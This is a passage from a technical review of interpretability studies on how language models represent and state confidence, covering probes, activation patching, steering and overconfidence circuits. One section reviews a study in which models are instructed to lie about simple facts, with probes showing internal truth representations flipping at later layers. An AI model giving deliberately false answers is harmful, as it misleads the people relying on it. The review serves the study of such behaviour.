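For example, if restoring an activation recovers half of the lost accuracy, it should also recover half of the lost confidence. The prediction explained over 60% of the variance in most cases, and it did better than randomly shuffled locations on 403 of 414 question–model pairs. Another experiment removed whole attention or MLP blocks. Accuracy and confidence again changed together more than chance would predict in 36 of 38 model–dataset combinations, although the median share of variance explained was only 33%.

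Teplica and colleagues conclude that confidence on recall questions may come mainly from the question-answering process itself. The results support a close connection, but several features of the experiments would also produce one if the circuits were separate:

- **Both computations need the subject.** Erasing a person's name removes the information needed to answer, but also what a separate name-recognition circuit would need. Restoring activations at the name would then help both.
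- **The probe reads the vector from which the model computes its answer.** It takes the last layer's output just before the unembedding. That vector determines the logits, so a change to the answer will often change the probe's output too, even if the model has no separate representation of confidence.
- **Removing a block can damage everything.** The team acknowledges that this sometimes destroys the model's ability to write coherent text. They also counted any change in the probe's output, up or down, because damage sometimes made it more confident. A wrong answer with higher confidence could therefore count as agreement.

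One of the probes shows how weak this test can be. For Llama 2 13B on a set of school science questions, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on questions the model gets right and on those it gets wrong) was 50.1%, about the same as guessing. Yet its average output predicted 84% of the variance in the model's accuracy when the team removed blocks. A probe's average output can therefore track overall damage to a model even when the probe doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at its cut-off.

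The answer and the confidence information also seemed to take separate paths, often reaching the end of the prompt through attention heads in different layers. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring activations at the token "Google" lowered the probability of the correct answer but raised the probe's confidence. The restoration experiment excluded questions where the model gave the correct token a probability of 5% or less, so it provided little evidence about confident mistakes, where the two signals should differ most.

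A better test would use a probe at a middle layer and look for interventions that change either the answer or the confidence, but not both. For example, swapping the activations for two equally familiar people should change the answer while leaving the confidence about the same. A researcher could also block only the heads that retrieve the fact. Confidence should then fall if it comes from answering, but stay high if it comes from recognising the name.

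### When the model is told to lie

Telling a model to lie lets researchers separate whether a statement is true from what the model is about to write about it. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" under neutral, truthful and deceptive prompts. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct judgement 97% of the time under the neutral prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral 7B mostly did not comply with the deceptive prompt and was still correct 92% of the time.

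Probes on the Llama model and on Gemma 2 9B predicted the instructed output under all three prompts, with the best results in the middle layers. Long and colleagues infer that the models retain the factual information and that later layers reverse the choice of word, though they note that their probes cannot prove this causally. Another weakness is that they trained a separate probe for each prompt. A model that always lies answers "True" to exactly the false statements, so a probe trained to predict its answers would score as well as one trained to predict whether the statements are true.

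Applying a probe trained under the truthful prompt to the deceptive one, without retraining, would show whether the probe detects truth or the model's coming output. It detects truth if it still identifies true statements, and the coming output if its predictions reverse. Statements on which the model fails to lie would provide a second check.

The team also compared sparse autoencoder features in the Llama model. Their activations differed sharply between the truthful and deceptive prompts around layers 10 to 15, but were similar for the truthful and neutral prompts. Some of that shift may represent the instruction itself, since the deceptive prompt contains words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly".

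### Correctness, familiarity or difficulty

Most of these signals have at least three possible explanations. A probe might detect whether a particular answer is right, whether the model is familiar with the subject, or whether the question is hard for models in general. These explanations usually predict the same results, because models tend to get easy questions about famous subjects right. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that P(IK) might measure general difficulty. The table lists comparisons for which the explanations predict different results.

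| Comparison | Correctness | Familiarity with the subject | General difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right and a wrong answer to the same question | Higher for the right answer | No difference | No difference |
| An obscure person the model answers correctly about, and a famous one it gets wrong | Higher for the obscure person | Higher for the famous person | Higher for whichever question most models find easier |
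| Questions that only model A gets right, and questions that only model B gets right | Each model's signal favours its own questions | Depends on what each model has read | Both models' signals favour the same questions |

A probe at the end of the question cannot pass the first test, because the activation it reads is the same whichever answer the model then samples. It can only predict how often the model will be right. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe at the answer to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question, accuracy improved on all three tasks. On some types of trivia question it rose by 30 to 40 points, mostly where the model showed no preference for the right answer. The difficulty of the question cannot explain these gains, because it is the same for all 30 answers. Familiarity with the answer could still explain them, if right answers tend to be better-known names.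 Questions where the wrong answer is more famous would test this, such as whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia.

Kadavath and colleagues ran the third comparison on two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training data. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on the questions only B got right. Model B's average was 41% on the first set and 48% on the second. If P(IK) reflected only a scale of difficulty shared by both models, both would have averaged higher on the same set. But each model had trained on its own record of right and wrong answers, so it could have learned from those labels alone which topics it usually gets right.

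To remove that advantage, they trained both models to predict the same record. Model B predicted its own record better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but both scored 0.863 on A's record. If P(IK) relied mainly on information that only the model itself had, A should have scored higher than B on A's record. Most of what these classifiers learned was therefore available from a different model, as general difficulty would be, and only a small part was specific to each model.

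## How a model produces a stated confidence

A model's activations can contain information about whether an answer is right that doesn't affect the confidence the model reports. Researchers have to trace the reported confidence back through the model to find out what information it depends on. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions, 77% of which the model answered correctly.

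### When confidence arises and what it measures

Kumaran and colleagues compared two accounts of when the model computes confidence. In the just-in-time account, the model computes confidence only when it has to write a rating, using the question and answer. In the cached account, it computes confidence as it processes the finished answer, stores the result in the activations there, and retrieves it if a user asks.

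They also compared two accounts from decision neuroscience of what confidence measures. In a first-order account, the signal that selects the answer also determines the confidence in it. For a language model, that signal is the answer's log-probability. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer, which can disagree with the choice.

When a model computes its confidence is a separate question from whether that confidence is first-order or second-order. A model could store a first-order signal while answering, or make a second-order evaluation only when asked for its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma stores its confidence early and that the stored signal is second-order. Their evidence for early storage is stronger than their evidence that the signal is second-order.

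### The prompt

Gemma first answered each question. The team then started a new run with a prompt in this order:

1. A sentence telling the model that it will see a question and an answer it gave before.
2. The question and the answer, which was usually a few tokens long.
3. A newline.
4. Instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).
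5. The word "Confidence" and a colon, after which the model writes its choice.

The reporting position is the final colon, where the model predicts the first token of its confidence rating. Each confidence class begins with a different token, so that token is enough to identify the model's choice. Attention uses only current and earlier tokens, so the activation at the newline before the instructions is the same whatever instructions follow. If that activation already holds a confidence, the model computed it before processing the request for a rating.

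Kumaran and colleagues describe this as confidence that arises automatically while the model answers. They reason that a transformer computes the same activations for text it reads as for text it wrote. That is true only if everything earlier in the prompt is also the same, which it wasn't here. In the original run, the confidence instructions came before the question. In the second run, the opening sentence presented the answer as an earlier one, which may hint that an evaluation is coming. The experiments therefore show what happens when Gemma rereads its answer, and concluding that the same happens whenever it answers a question is a further inference.

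### Changing the activations at the newline

For the steering experiment, the team took the mean activation on 25 questions that the model rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the mean on 25 that it rated "No chance". The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They scaled it to 6% or 15% of the activation's usual length and added or subtracted it at one position and one layer. The stated confidence rose when they added the vector at the newline and fell when they subtracted it. Under the just-in-time account, steering at the newline should have no effect, because that position should not yet hold any confidence.

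Steering at the last token of the answer also worked. The team set this result aside because that token is part of the answer, so steering there could change the model's representation of what it answered. Steering at the first answer token had no effect.

The patching experiment used 200 questions on which the model was highly confident. The team replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, so the model no longer had access to its answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest class. The team then restored the original activation at one position.

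Restoring the newline's activation at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation recovered none (−1.4%). Restoring the activation at the reporting position at a late layer recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the late activation there directly determines the rating. Kumaran and colleagues call the newline's activation sufficient to restore confidence. "Partly sufficient" would be more accurate, since three quarters of the loss remained, although they point out that the corrupted answer was still affecting every other position.

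The ablation replaced the newline's activation with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence questions. This partly disrupted the ratings, so the model uses that activation to some extent in an ordinary run.

The last intervention copied the newline's activation from one question (the donor) into the run for another (the recipient). Half the swaps were between questions with similar confidence, and half were between a high-confidence question and a low-confidence one. Each donor was matched to its recipient by question and answer length. Swaps across confidence levels moved the rating towards the donor's level and changed it more than same-confidence swaps did.

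The table shows where each intervention had its largest effect in Gemma's 62 layers.

| Intervention | Newline | Reporting position | Token after the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Layers 21–25 | Layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Restoring after corruption | Layer 25 | After layer 30 | No effect |
| Ablation | Layer 25 | After layer 30 | No effect |
| Swap | Layer 26 | Later than at the newline | No effect |

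The order of the layers is consistent with the model storing confidence at the newline and later moving it to the reporting position. The last column is an important control. A probe can also decode confidence from the token after the newline, but changing the activation there did not change the rating.

Unnatural activations are an unlikely explanation for these effects. Kumaran and colleagues report that all the altered activations stayed within the normal range, but this isn't quite right for the stronger steering. The newline's steered activation had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 to the original, while 95% of pairs of newline activations from different questions had a similarity of at least 0.998. However, steering at the next token moved the activation there about as far and had no effect.

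The swap comes closest to the causal-model test of a confidence variable described earlier. The activation at the newline is unlikely to hold the word the model is about to write, because the model has not yet seen the list of classes. The same-confidence swaps show that inserting another question's content is not enough to shift the rating in a consistent direction, but they don't rule out a feature such as the obscurity of the subject, which would also differ between high- and low-confidence donors. If the newline held "obscure subject" and later layers converted that into a low rating, the results would look the same. The team's claim that the swap rules out content features that merely correlate with confidence is therefore too strong. Matching the donors by how well known their subjects are would help to separate confidence from obscurity.

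### How much of the stated confidence comes from log-probability

To find out what the stored signal contains, the team trained probes on 3,000 questions. The probes could decode both the stated confidence and the answer's correctness at the newline in earlier layers than at the reporting position. The team then tested how much of the variation in stated confidence the answer's token probabilities could explain, using six measures: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the log-probabilities of its first and last tokens.

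The share of variance that belongs to the activations alone is

R²(unique) = R²(activations and log-probabilities together) − R²(log-probabilities)

where R² is the share of the variance in stated confidence that a regression explains on questions held out from training. All six log-probability measures together explained 10.0%. The newline's activation at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

So stated confidence in Gemma is not a simple readout of these log-probabilities. How large the additional signal is, and whether the model uses all of it, is less clear:

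- **The layer.** The 38% comes from layer 40, but changing the newline has its largest effects around layer 25. Some of the decoded information may come too late to influence the rating.
- **The total.** Elsewhere in the same study, a probe at the newline explains about 75% of the variance, which would leave at least 65% after subtracting the log-probabilities' 10%. The two analyses used different penalties on the size of the regression weights, which may be the reason, but Kumaran and colleagues don't reconcile the figures.
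- **The stability of the ratings.** The confidence that Gemma stated in the original run explained only 40% of the variance in the confidence it stated in the second run, for the same questions and answers. Part of what log-probability fails to explain is therefore specific to one version of the prompt.
- **The missing alternatives.** The six measures describe only the tokens that the model wrote, so they depend on phrasing. A signal that tracked the total probability of an answer's meaning would explain variance beyond all six, yet it would still reflect the process that selected the answer.

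The team tested the first-order account more directly at the last token before the answer, where the final activation produces the probabilities of the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation at this position had no effect on the stated confidence, though a probe there explained about 20% of its variance. The team concludes that the model has access to evidence from generating the answer but mostly doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

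This null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because later positions cannot attend to the last layer's output (the same limit applies to entropy neurons). A later token therefore could not copy the exact log-probability even if the report depended on it. The model would have to use an earlier signal that correlates with the log-probability, or estimate it again while processing the answer.

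### The path from the answer to the report

Finally, the team blocked attention between chosen positions, so that information could not pass directly from one to the other. They used the original prompt and a shorter one that asked for a single digit from 0 to 9, which left far fewer tokens between the newline and the reporting position. Gemma's confidence was slightly less informative with the short prompt (AUROC 0.68). The table gives the share of questions on which blocking changed the first token of the rating.

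| Attention blocked | Prompt | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting position to the token after the newline (control) | Short | About 10% |
| Reporting position to the question and answer | Short | About 10% |
| Reporting position to the newline | Short | About 21% |
| Newline to the answer | Short | About 20% |
| Reporting position to the question and answer | Long | About 10%, same as the control |
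| Reporting position to the newline | Long | No effect beyond the control |
| All later positions to the newline | Long | 20% |
| All later positions to the last answer token | Long | 50% |
| The same, but leaving the newline's access open | Long | 20% |
| All later positions to the whole answer | Long | 70% |
| The same, but leaving the newline's access open | Long | 40% |

With the short prompt, blocking the path from the answer to the newline had the largest effect at layers 22–28, and blocking the path from the newline to the reporting position did at layers 30–36. This matches the order in the earlier experiments. The long prompt has more than a hundred tokens of instructions after the newline. The team suggests that confidence reaches the reporting position through some of these tokens, which would explain why blocking the direct path had no effect with that prompt.

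The newline is an important relay, but it is not the only one. In the long prompt, letting only the newline attend to the answer reduced the share of changed ratings by 30 percentage points. When no later token could attend to the newline, 80% of the ratings still began with the same token.

These results count strongly against the simplest version of just-in-time computation, in which the reporting position itself takes information from the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues say that the results rule out just-in-time computation, but the model could also compute confidence at the instruction tokens, after it reads that it must give a rating and before it reaches the final colon. Those tokens can attend to the answer, and blocking only the final colon's attention would not stop them. The steering and swap results show that confidence is already present at the newline, so computation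 at the instruction tokens can't be the full explanation, but the model might compute part of its confidence at each stage. In their conclusion, Kumaran and colleagues more carefully call cached retrieval "the dominant rather than the sole" pathway.

The team also did not test whether the results hold when the instructions are paraphrased or when a prompt tells the model to sound certain or uncertain, though both variations matter for practical use. Such a prompt might change the stored confidence or only how the model converts it into words. They did not identify the attention heads that carry confidence to the reporting position either.

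### Other models and tasks

The main pattern held when Gemma gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and when it answered maths problems or multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On MMLU, however, the swaps worked mainly in one direction, perhaps because Gemma was highly confident on most questions. The pattern also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, although steering had weaker effects there.

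Magistral Small 24B, a reasoning model from Mistral AI, is a harder case because it writes a long trace before its answer. The team gave it the full trace and answer, then a newline and a request to rate its confidence. It answered "Almost certain" about 92% of the time. Corrupting the question, trace and answer lowered its confidence, and restoring the original activations at the newline recovered a substantial part of the loss. Swapping activations at the newline also shifted its ratings, mostly upwards.

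But ablating the newline changed Magistral's ratings no more than ablating the next token did. Probing showed that information about confidence increased over the trace, and that the trace's last token held about as much of it as the newline. The team infers that the model can take its confidence from the trace when the newline is missing. Backup heads in GPT-2 similarly hide the effect of an ablation.

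Alternatively, Magistral may normally take its confidence from the trace and use the newline only when an experiment removes its other sources. Ablating the newline together with the end of the trace would help test this. If both normally contribute, the damage should be greater than from ablating the trace alone. A trace may also contain phrases such as "I'm not sure", so some of the confidence that a probe finds there could come from what the model has already written about its uncertainty.

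### Insight or bias

Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as a "richer" evaluation of answer quality. The variance that log-probability doesn't explain could reflect better information about whether the answer is right, or influences unrelated to correctness. For example, if Gemma added 20 points to its confidence in every answer about sport, this would add variance that log-probability doesn't explain, but it wouldn't make the confidence more accurate.

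The mean log-probability of the answer predicts correctness better than stated confidence does, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Stated confidence should have had the higher AUROC if it combined everything in the log-probability with further useful information, and did so well.

The two could still carry different information. If their errors were independent and their scores followed normal distributions of equal spread, combining them would give an AUROC of about 0.81, but the study doesn't report a combined score. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence added little information about correctness beyond calibrated log-probability (a median of 2% of the explained variance), which suggests a smaller gain.

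A second-order signal can be inaccurate. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge this, citing evidence that people become more confident in an option after choosing it and that language models show similar biases. A separate evaluation may therefore add its own errors.

### Detecting and correcting errors

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stored signal also helps a model notice its mistakes. They compare answering to recall in human memory, and noticing a mistake to recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that their guess is wrong.

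Gemma was shown its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct, then asked for a second answer. It labeled 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC of each measure for predicting whether Gemma would label an answer as correct.

| Predictor | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer log-probability | 0.67 | 0.53 |
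| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Best combination of measures outside the activations | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the newline, layer 30 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The newline comes before the request to check the answer, so the model's verdict is largely determined before it processes that request. A classifier given only the wording and length of the question and answer scored 0.56, so surface cues are unlikely to explain the probe's success.

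The paper argues that a first-order system could never detect its own errors, because it always chooses the answer it considers most likely. This is true when there are only two options, but trivia questions have many. A model that gives Jane Austen a probability of 30% and seven other authors 10% each should answer "Jane Austen" and, if asked, say that this is probably wrong. Better evidence against a first-order account is that stated confidence predicts fairly well which wrong answers Gemma will reject, while log-probability barely predicts this.

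But the table measures agreement with the model's own verdict, not with the truth, and two self-assessments can agree because they share a bias. Stated confidence again did slightly worse than log-probability at predicting whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76.

A further experiment shows that stated confidence depends on the particular answer. For 1,929 questions, the team presented wrong answers written by another model and attributed them to a candidate.

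| Wrong answer shown | Approved by Gemma | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible alternative | 31% | 31% |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 12% |
| From an unrelated subject | 2% | 6% |

The questions were the same in every row, so their difficulty can't explain the differences. This is a real form of insight, but a first-order signal could also produce it, since Gemma would presumably give these answers a low probability if it answered the questions itself.

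Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers on the same set of questions. Comparing this with its approval rate for the other model's wrong answers isn't a fair test of whether it favours its own work. Gemma's errors came from questions it couldn't answer, whereas the other model's were spread across all the questions, most of which Gemma could answer.

Asking for a second answer raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model always picked its most likely token, so the gain can't come from random sampling, and the authors attribute it to the evaluation stored at the newline. But the first prompt prohibited reasoning, while the second allowed it. The second answers often contained some reasoning, which alone might have improved accuracy.

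When the first answer was wrong and the model changed it, the newline probe also predicted whether the revised answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.61. The model's stated confidence and its other outputs were close to chance. This suggests that the activations hold a little information about correct alternatives that the model's outputs don't reflect. The probe did considerably better on the answers written by the other model, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86.

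To check whether the signal only measured how well the model knew each subject, the team also trained a P(IK) probe, using 20 sampled answers to each question. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, which the team takes as evidence that the signals are independent. This is weak evidence, because nearly perpendicular directions can still carry much of the same information. In the team's own results, a probe trained to predict Gemma's verdicts on a language-inference task had a cosine similarity of 0.13 to the trivia probe, yet it predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.93. Stronger evidence is that the newline probe improved predictions of which answers Gemma would change, even after the team accounted for Gemma's success rate over the 20 samples.

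For the causal experiments, they measured sensitivity to errors as

d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

where z converts a share into the matching point on a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means that the model approves right and wrong answers equally often. Corrupting the answer lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, a recovery of 74%. Ablating the newline alone had no effect at any layer. At layer 27, ablating the last answer token left a d′ of 0.82, and ablating the newline as well reduced it to 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping information, and the newline matters most when the other is damaged. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

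### Evidence from another group

The teams behind these two studies overlap heavily, so neither is an independent check on the other. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, approached stated confidence from the other end, at the University of Virginia. They used two smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then gave a confidence from 0 to 99. To find the components that raise confidence in wrong answers, they replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one and traced the effect on

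mean logit of six high ratings − mean logit of six low ratings

at the last token of the prompt. The components with the largest causal effects were mainly in the middle and later layers, and at least eight of the top ten in each model were the same across different sets of questions.

These results fit the just-in-time account and the late stage of the cached account equally well, because the last token has to produce the rating in both. In the cached account, it does so by converting a stored signal. Zhao and colleagues cite the cached account but did not repeat the experiments at the newline. Running the swap between high- and low-confidence questions in their two models would directly replicate the original experiment, and matching the donors by how well known their subjects are would make it a stronger test than the original.

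## Why stated confidence departs from correctness

A model is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the share of answers it gets right. Its reports are saturated when nearly all of them are at the top of the scale.

Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, is overconfident, and its stated confidence barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) asked it 1,000 trivia questions and had it state its confidence as a percentage after each answer. It got 57% right but reported near-maximum confidence 98% of the time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. The model's internal signals were much more informative. The entropy of its first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701, and a linear probe on a middle layer reached 0.837.

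### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models hold accurate information about their chances of answering correctly but fail to use it when they state their confidence. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly base versions. They used separate prompts to ask for only an answer, only the model's confidence that it could answer correctly, or both.

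They sampled 50 answers to each question to measure the model's success rate, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activation at the end of the answer-only prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80. A second linear probe predicted stated confidence from the confidence-only prompt. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

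Two nearly perpendicular probes can still share information, as Gemma's error-detection probes did. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions each for confidence and accuracy, and tested each probe after removing the other property's directions. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its explained variance, and the accuracy probe kept 72–96%. This suggests the two properties are mostly separate, with some overlap at certain layers.

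Another of their measurements shows more overlap. They computed a confidence direction by subtracting the mean activation on low-confidence examples from the mean on high-confidence ones, and an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine similarity between the two reached 0.26 under the confidence-only prompt. That is low, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost never be that similar, so "weakly related" would describe the results better than "orthogonal".

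The accuracy probe may also detect general difficulty, as the P(IK) probes may, because it reads an activation from before the model answers. In addition, the probe learned from labels based on 50 answers per question, and nothing suggests that the model received comparable feedback when it learned to write confidence ratings. Miao and Ungar's claim that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong is therefore stronger than their evidence.

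### Asking for an answer and a confidence together

When the prompt asked the model to both solve a problem and rate its confidence, the confidence and accuracy directions pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.63 at one layer. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that the part of the model that rates confidence responds to the effort of solving a hard problem as if it were engagement, which raises the rating.

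The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The prompt asks for the confidence first and the solution second, and the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The result shows that adding a request to solve the problem changes how the two directions relate. Testing the effect of reasoning would require asking for the confidence after the solution and recording activations at that point.

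Miao and Ungar also found that steering a model's stated confidence while it was solving a problem made its answers less accurate. Whatever the cause, this is a good reason to collect the answer and the confidence in separate runs.

### Steering the report towards a probe's estimate

To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked the model each question under 11 framings, ranging from telling it to assume it was probably wrong to telling it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation when the model reported under 25% confidence from the mean when it reported over 75%, then averaged these differences across questions. This controls for difficulty and topic, because both sides of the subtraction use the same question. They say it also controls for framing, but the framings are what made the reports differ, so the vector may mainly represent how confident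 the prompt told the model to be.

The vector controlled stated confidence well. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean stated confidence on maths problems fell from 45% to 18% with strong negative steering and rose to 86% with strong positive steering. A vector built from maths problems also worked on general knowledge questions, although in Qwen it only moved the mean from 58% to 69% over the same range of steering strengths.

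Their correction method uses the vector and the accuracy probe together:

1. Run the model on the answer-only prompt and use the probe to estimate its chance of success. Adjust the estimate with a curve fitted on held-out questions.
2. On other held-out questions, try steering strengths from −2 to 2 and record the mean stated confidence at each strength.
3. For a new question, look up the strength that produces the probe's estimate on average.
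4. Run the model on the confidence-only prompt with that strength, and average 50 reports.

The table gives the calibration error on maths problems.

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the reduction as four- to sevenfold, which doesn't match these results. More importantly, their method makes the model repeat the probe's estimate. A program could print that estimate directly and would probably be at least as accurate, because steering adds its own errors. The study doesn't report the probe's score on its own, so we can't check this. The results show that success is predictable from activations and that researchers can control the model's stated confidence, but not that the model has begun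 to use its own accuracy signal.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Miao and Ungar assume that a model's stated confidence should convey its estimate of its accuracy but fails to. Kumaran proposes that stated confidence instead mainly conveys how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

The experiment had two stages. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told what would follow. A second prompt then showed it the answer and offered a choice. If it committed, a fictitious user would see the answer. If it abstained, the user would see "I don't know." Commitment in this study means choosing the first option. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran computed

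decision–truth gap = AUROC for predicting the choice − AUROC for predicting correctness

The main tests used four models without reasoning traces, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Stated confidence predicted the model's later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median gap of 0.13 between the two. The median gap was only 0.02 for the log-probability of the chosen option. Stated confidence also had a positive gap in 15 of 16 tests on reasoning models.

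A positive gap can occur even when stated confidence is the model's best estimate of being correct. For example, if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 40%, its confidence will perfectly predict whether it abstains. Kumaran therefore separates stated confidence from log-probability statistically. Subtracting the part of stated confidence that log-probability predicts leaves a remainder specific to stated confidence, and the reverse subtraction leaves a remainder specific to log-probability. The table gives median AUROCs for each.

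| Measure | Predicts correctness | Predicts the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with log-probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Log-probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of stated confidence that does not help predict correctness still predicts what the model will do. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, this part would be pure noise and would not predict the model's behavior either.

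That argument requires the noise to affect the report but not the choice. A model that overestimates its knowledge of films will report too much confidence on film questions and also commit to too many of its answers. The remainder will then predict the choice but not correctness, as in the table, even though the same error affects both the report and the choice and the model has no separate commitment signal. The experiment shows that stated confidence and the later choice share an influence unrelated to correctness, but not whether that influence is a disposition to commit or a mistaken belief about being right.

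Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations immediately after the answer, before the model saw the second prompt. A probe for whether the model would later keep its answer reached an AUROC of about 0.94, so that choice was largely determined before the second prompt. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Some gap is expected on any account, because the choice depends only on the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts the model may have wrong.

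Steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence shifted its later choices. This is causal evidence that stated confidence and choices draw on the same internal state. That state could be readiness to commit, but it could also be belief that the answer is right, since a model more convinced of its answer should also commit more often. Telling the model that a wrong answer would be very harmful could separate these explanations, because it should make the model less ready to commit without changing the chance that it is right. If its stated confidence also falls, then stated confidence tracks readiness to commit.

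For reasoning models, log-probability is not clearly better than stated confidence. Stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven tests where Kumaran could compare the two, perhaps because the probability of a final answer token captures little of the uncertainty in a long reasoning trace.

### A circuit for confidence in the model's own answer

To find the components behind overconfidence in two 3-billion-parameter models, Zhao and colleagues swapped a model's wrong answer for the true one and measured the change in the gap between high and low ratings. In full, that gap is

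D = mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

with each number represented by its first token. Using a difference has two advantages. A change that raises every logit cancels out, and an intervention that merely damages the model is less likely to look like a drop in confidence. Changes in D correlated well with changes in the confidence the models actually wrote (0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama).

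Putting in the true answer lowered D sharply for some questions, raised it for others and had little effect on the rest. The team searched for the circuit using only the first group, since opposite effects would cancel in an average. For a connection from component a to component b, the score was

score = (a's output with the wrong answer − a's output with the true answer) · (average gradient of D with respect to b's input)

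The first part measures how much the swap changes a's output, and the second measures how strongly D responds to a change in b's input. They averaged the gradient over five points between the two runs, then added up the scores of each component's connections.

In Qwen, nearly all the top components were MLP blocks in the last third of the network. Llama's top components included two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and MLP blocks throughout the network, but ablating several of the early blocks individually had no effect.

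The strongest 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total in each model, reproduced at least 70% of the effect on their own, and larger circuits reproduced over 85%. Removing only those 3,000 eliminated 74–79% of D. These results provide little evidence about where the confidence came from, since the last token has to produce the rating in any case.

A control experiment on Qwen helps clarify what the circuit responds to. The team replaced the model's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. In their example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

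| Substitute | Example | Mean change in D |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four substitutes for the model's own answer lowered its confidence by about the same amount and led to similar sets of components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses confidence in what the model said, largely regardless of whether it is true. In the earlier experiment with another model's answers, by contrast, Gemma 3 27B was much less confident in unrelated answers than in plausible ones. The difference could be due to model size or to the choice of questions, since Zhao and colleagues kept only those where the true answer lowered D.

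The search also covered only wrong answers, so "overconfidence circuit" may be too narrow a name. The same components might raise the model's confidence in every answer, right or wrong. To test this, a researcher could start with confident right answers, replace them with wrong ones, and see whether the search finds different components. If it finds the same ones, the circuit produces confidence in general, including confidence in wrong answers.

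### Testing the recalibration result

Zhao and colleagues then altered the top ten components in two ways while the models rated their confidence. Mean ablation replaced each component's activation with its average over runs containing the true answer. Steering subtracted a multiple of the overconfident direction from the activation. Neither could affect the answers, because the models had already given them. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

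| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Reducing the ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 looks like a near-perfect repair, but a useless report could score almost the same. If a model gets a share p of its answers right and always reports a confidence of c, then

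Brier = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

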